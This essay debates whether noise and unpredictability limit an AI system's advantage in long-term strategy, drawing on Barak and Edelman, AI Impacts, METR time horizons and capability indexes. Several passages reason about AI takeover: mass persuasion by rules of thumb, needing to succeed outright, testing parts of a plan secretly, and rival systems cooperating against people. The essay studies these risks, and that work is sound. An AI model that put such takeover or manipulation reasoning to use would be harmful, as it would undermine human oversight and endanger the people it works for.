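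Another disagreement concerns headroom, the distance between human performance and the best possible. AI Impacts illustrates it with three games. Tic-tac-toe leaves no headroom because people already play it perfectly. Chess leaves a lot, as programs have shown. Planning several bounces ahead in pinball leaves almost none because neither people nor machines can do it. Barak and Edelman in effect place long-term strategy close to pinball. Their critics place it closer to chess, partly because a person can read only a limited amount. A chief executive might read a thousand pages of reports in a day, and those reports leave out nearly everything that happened in the company. An AI system could read the underlying records of every sale, delivery and complaint. Neither side has tested whether this would improve strategy or only daily operations.

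AI Impacts also doubts that an AI system could manipulate people at will. Brain activity can be chaotic enough to become unpredictable in less than a second, so a system couldn't copy a particular person's brain, test thousands of messages on the copy and send the one that works. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about how people tend to react, as human persuaders do. AI Impacts suspects that this keeps the limit on its persuasiveness fairly low. But a persuader who can approach thousands of people only needs rules that work on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with professional canvassers suggests that better rules exist than the ones people use.

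The sides also differ over what counts as winning. A company only has to do better than its rivals, so if all of them forecast badly, the one that forecasts slightly less badly gains customers. To take over the world, an AI system would have to succeed outright, so noise that makes everybody's plans fail protects people. When a plan has many steps that must all work, a stronger side can be far more likely to succeed than a weaker one and still usually fail.

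A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that AI needs only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so the essay would have to rule out every such strategy. The commenter is right about the burden of proof, because showing that most elaborate plans fail doesn't show that all of them do. But the AI would have to recognise the good plan in advance, and noise makes that difficult if it has only one attempt. Being able to test parts of a plan secretly and with little effort would help it much more than having a long list of plans.

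### How the paradox of skill could return

So far the gap between the AI system and its opponents has been held fixed. The paradox of skill would apply again if the gap narrowed while they all improved.

AI tools could narrow the gap by making people better. If an AI system performs 10σ above unaided people, and tools raise people by 9σ, the remaining gap is 1σ and the AI system wins 76 percent of contests instead of practically all of them. This worked in chess in the 1990s and 2000s, when teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared and chess programs became much stronger, presumably because the human partner no longer added anything. They expect strategy to be different because the real world is much less predictable than chess, which makes elaborate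 plans less useful.

A company that relies on AI advisers could still end up like the chess teams. If the chief executive makes decisions based on the advisers' summaries, the executive's reading speed and judgement still limit the company. If the advisers make nearly all the decisions, the company performs almost as well as one run by an AI, but only because an AI is effectively running it. Tools close the gap completely only when the person contributes very little. Barak and Edelman can answer that company boards would be reluctant to follow an AI system blindly, so a human leader has an advantage in winning trust.

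Defenders also need AI systems that don't share the attacker's faults or aims, because otherwise the systems will fail when people need them. One way to reduce this risk is to have the systems produce work that is easy to check. Barak and Edelman suggest using them to write software with a mathematical proof that it behaves as its designers specified, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Such a proof covers only what the specification describes, however, and an attacker can still go through the hardware or the staff. If a defence passes every check and still fails in a staged attack, the specification probably left something out.

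The gap could also close between rival AI systems. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability. GPT-4 led that index for about a year. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of those changes were between two models from the same company. The data site Globaia counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

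These counts measure how often the lead changes, but not how large it is. Two laboratories that release models in turn will swap places constantly even if each new model is far better than the last. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, discusses a chart on which the top model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent. That suggests convergence, but the percentages depend on where the index puts its zero, which is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings. A gap in months is easier to interpret. According to Globaia, the length of task that AI systems can do doubles every four months. At that pace, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 2^(7 ÷ 4) = 3.4 times shorter, and a model 14 months behind tasks about 11 times shorter. If progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a wider gap in ability. The index also leaves out unreleased models, so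 the true leader may be further ahead than it seems.

If rival systems do stay close in ability, the paradox applies to the contest between them, and luck, computing power or the first use of a new idea will often decide which one wins. People might still have no chance against any of them, just as either of two evenly matched top chess programs would beat the human world champion. Closeness can help people by stopping any one system from overpowering all the others, as long as the systems oppose one another. If they cooperated, people would face their combined ability.

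### Longer tasks since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, AI systems could do only short tasks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had succeeded mainly in games. Barak and Edelman expected long tasks to remain hard to learn. If each action has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 percent of 10-step attempts reach the reward, but only about 0.6 percent of 100-step attempts do, so the system almost never gets a reward to learn from.

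Progress on long tasks has since been fast. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a length of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out four months after the essay. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers results beyond 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a newer test, MirrorCode, in which models work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. The best model had scored 56 percent by July 2026. The obstacle that Barak and Edelman described has therefore been much less serious than they expected, at least in software.

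If the length of task that AI systems can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in seven doublings, or 28 months. This would not settle the argument about strategy, because METR's hours measure how much work a task takes, not how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. A program that would take a person a year to write can be tested the afternoon it is finished, so writing it is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, however large the program. A ten-year strategy gives one result in ten years, and nobody can go back to the start and try again, as a system can when it practises chess.

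An AI system finishing a program also faces no opponent. In a conflict, opponents study the system and change their behaviour, which can expose faults that ordinary tests rarely trigger, as happened with the Go program KataGo. Reliability is a separate problem. A year of work is 125 stages of 16 hours each. A system that has a 99 percent chance of completing each stage, and can't repair its failures, completes all 125 only 28 percent of the time.

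On the other hand, a system that can work for weeks can more easily replace prediction with control, because it can check how a plan is going and revise it, as the planner does in Millner and Heyen's model. Much of what people call long-term strategy may consist of short pieces of reasoning about distant questions, repeated as news arrives. If so, progress on tasks of hours and weeks will carry over to conflicts that last for years, and the test scores are more informative than Barak and Edelman's distinction implies.

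Forecasting could test the central claim more directly. Researchers would put the same questions to AI systems, to people with AI tools and to a simple rule such as "things will stay as they are", with deadlines of one month, one year and three years. If Barak and Edelman are right, the AI systems' lead over the other two will shrink steadily with longer deadlines. If the simple rule were right nearly every time, no forecaster could stand out and the test would mislead, so the questions should be ones on which the rule often fails. Even a clear result would only measure prediction. To measure control, researchers would have to let the competitors act and revise their plans, for example by having each run many small businesses for several years.
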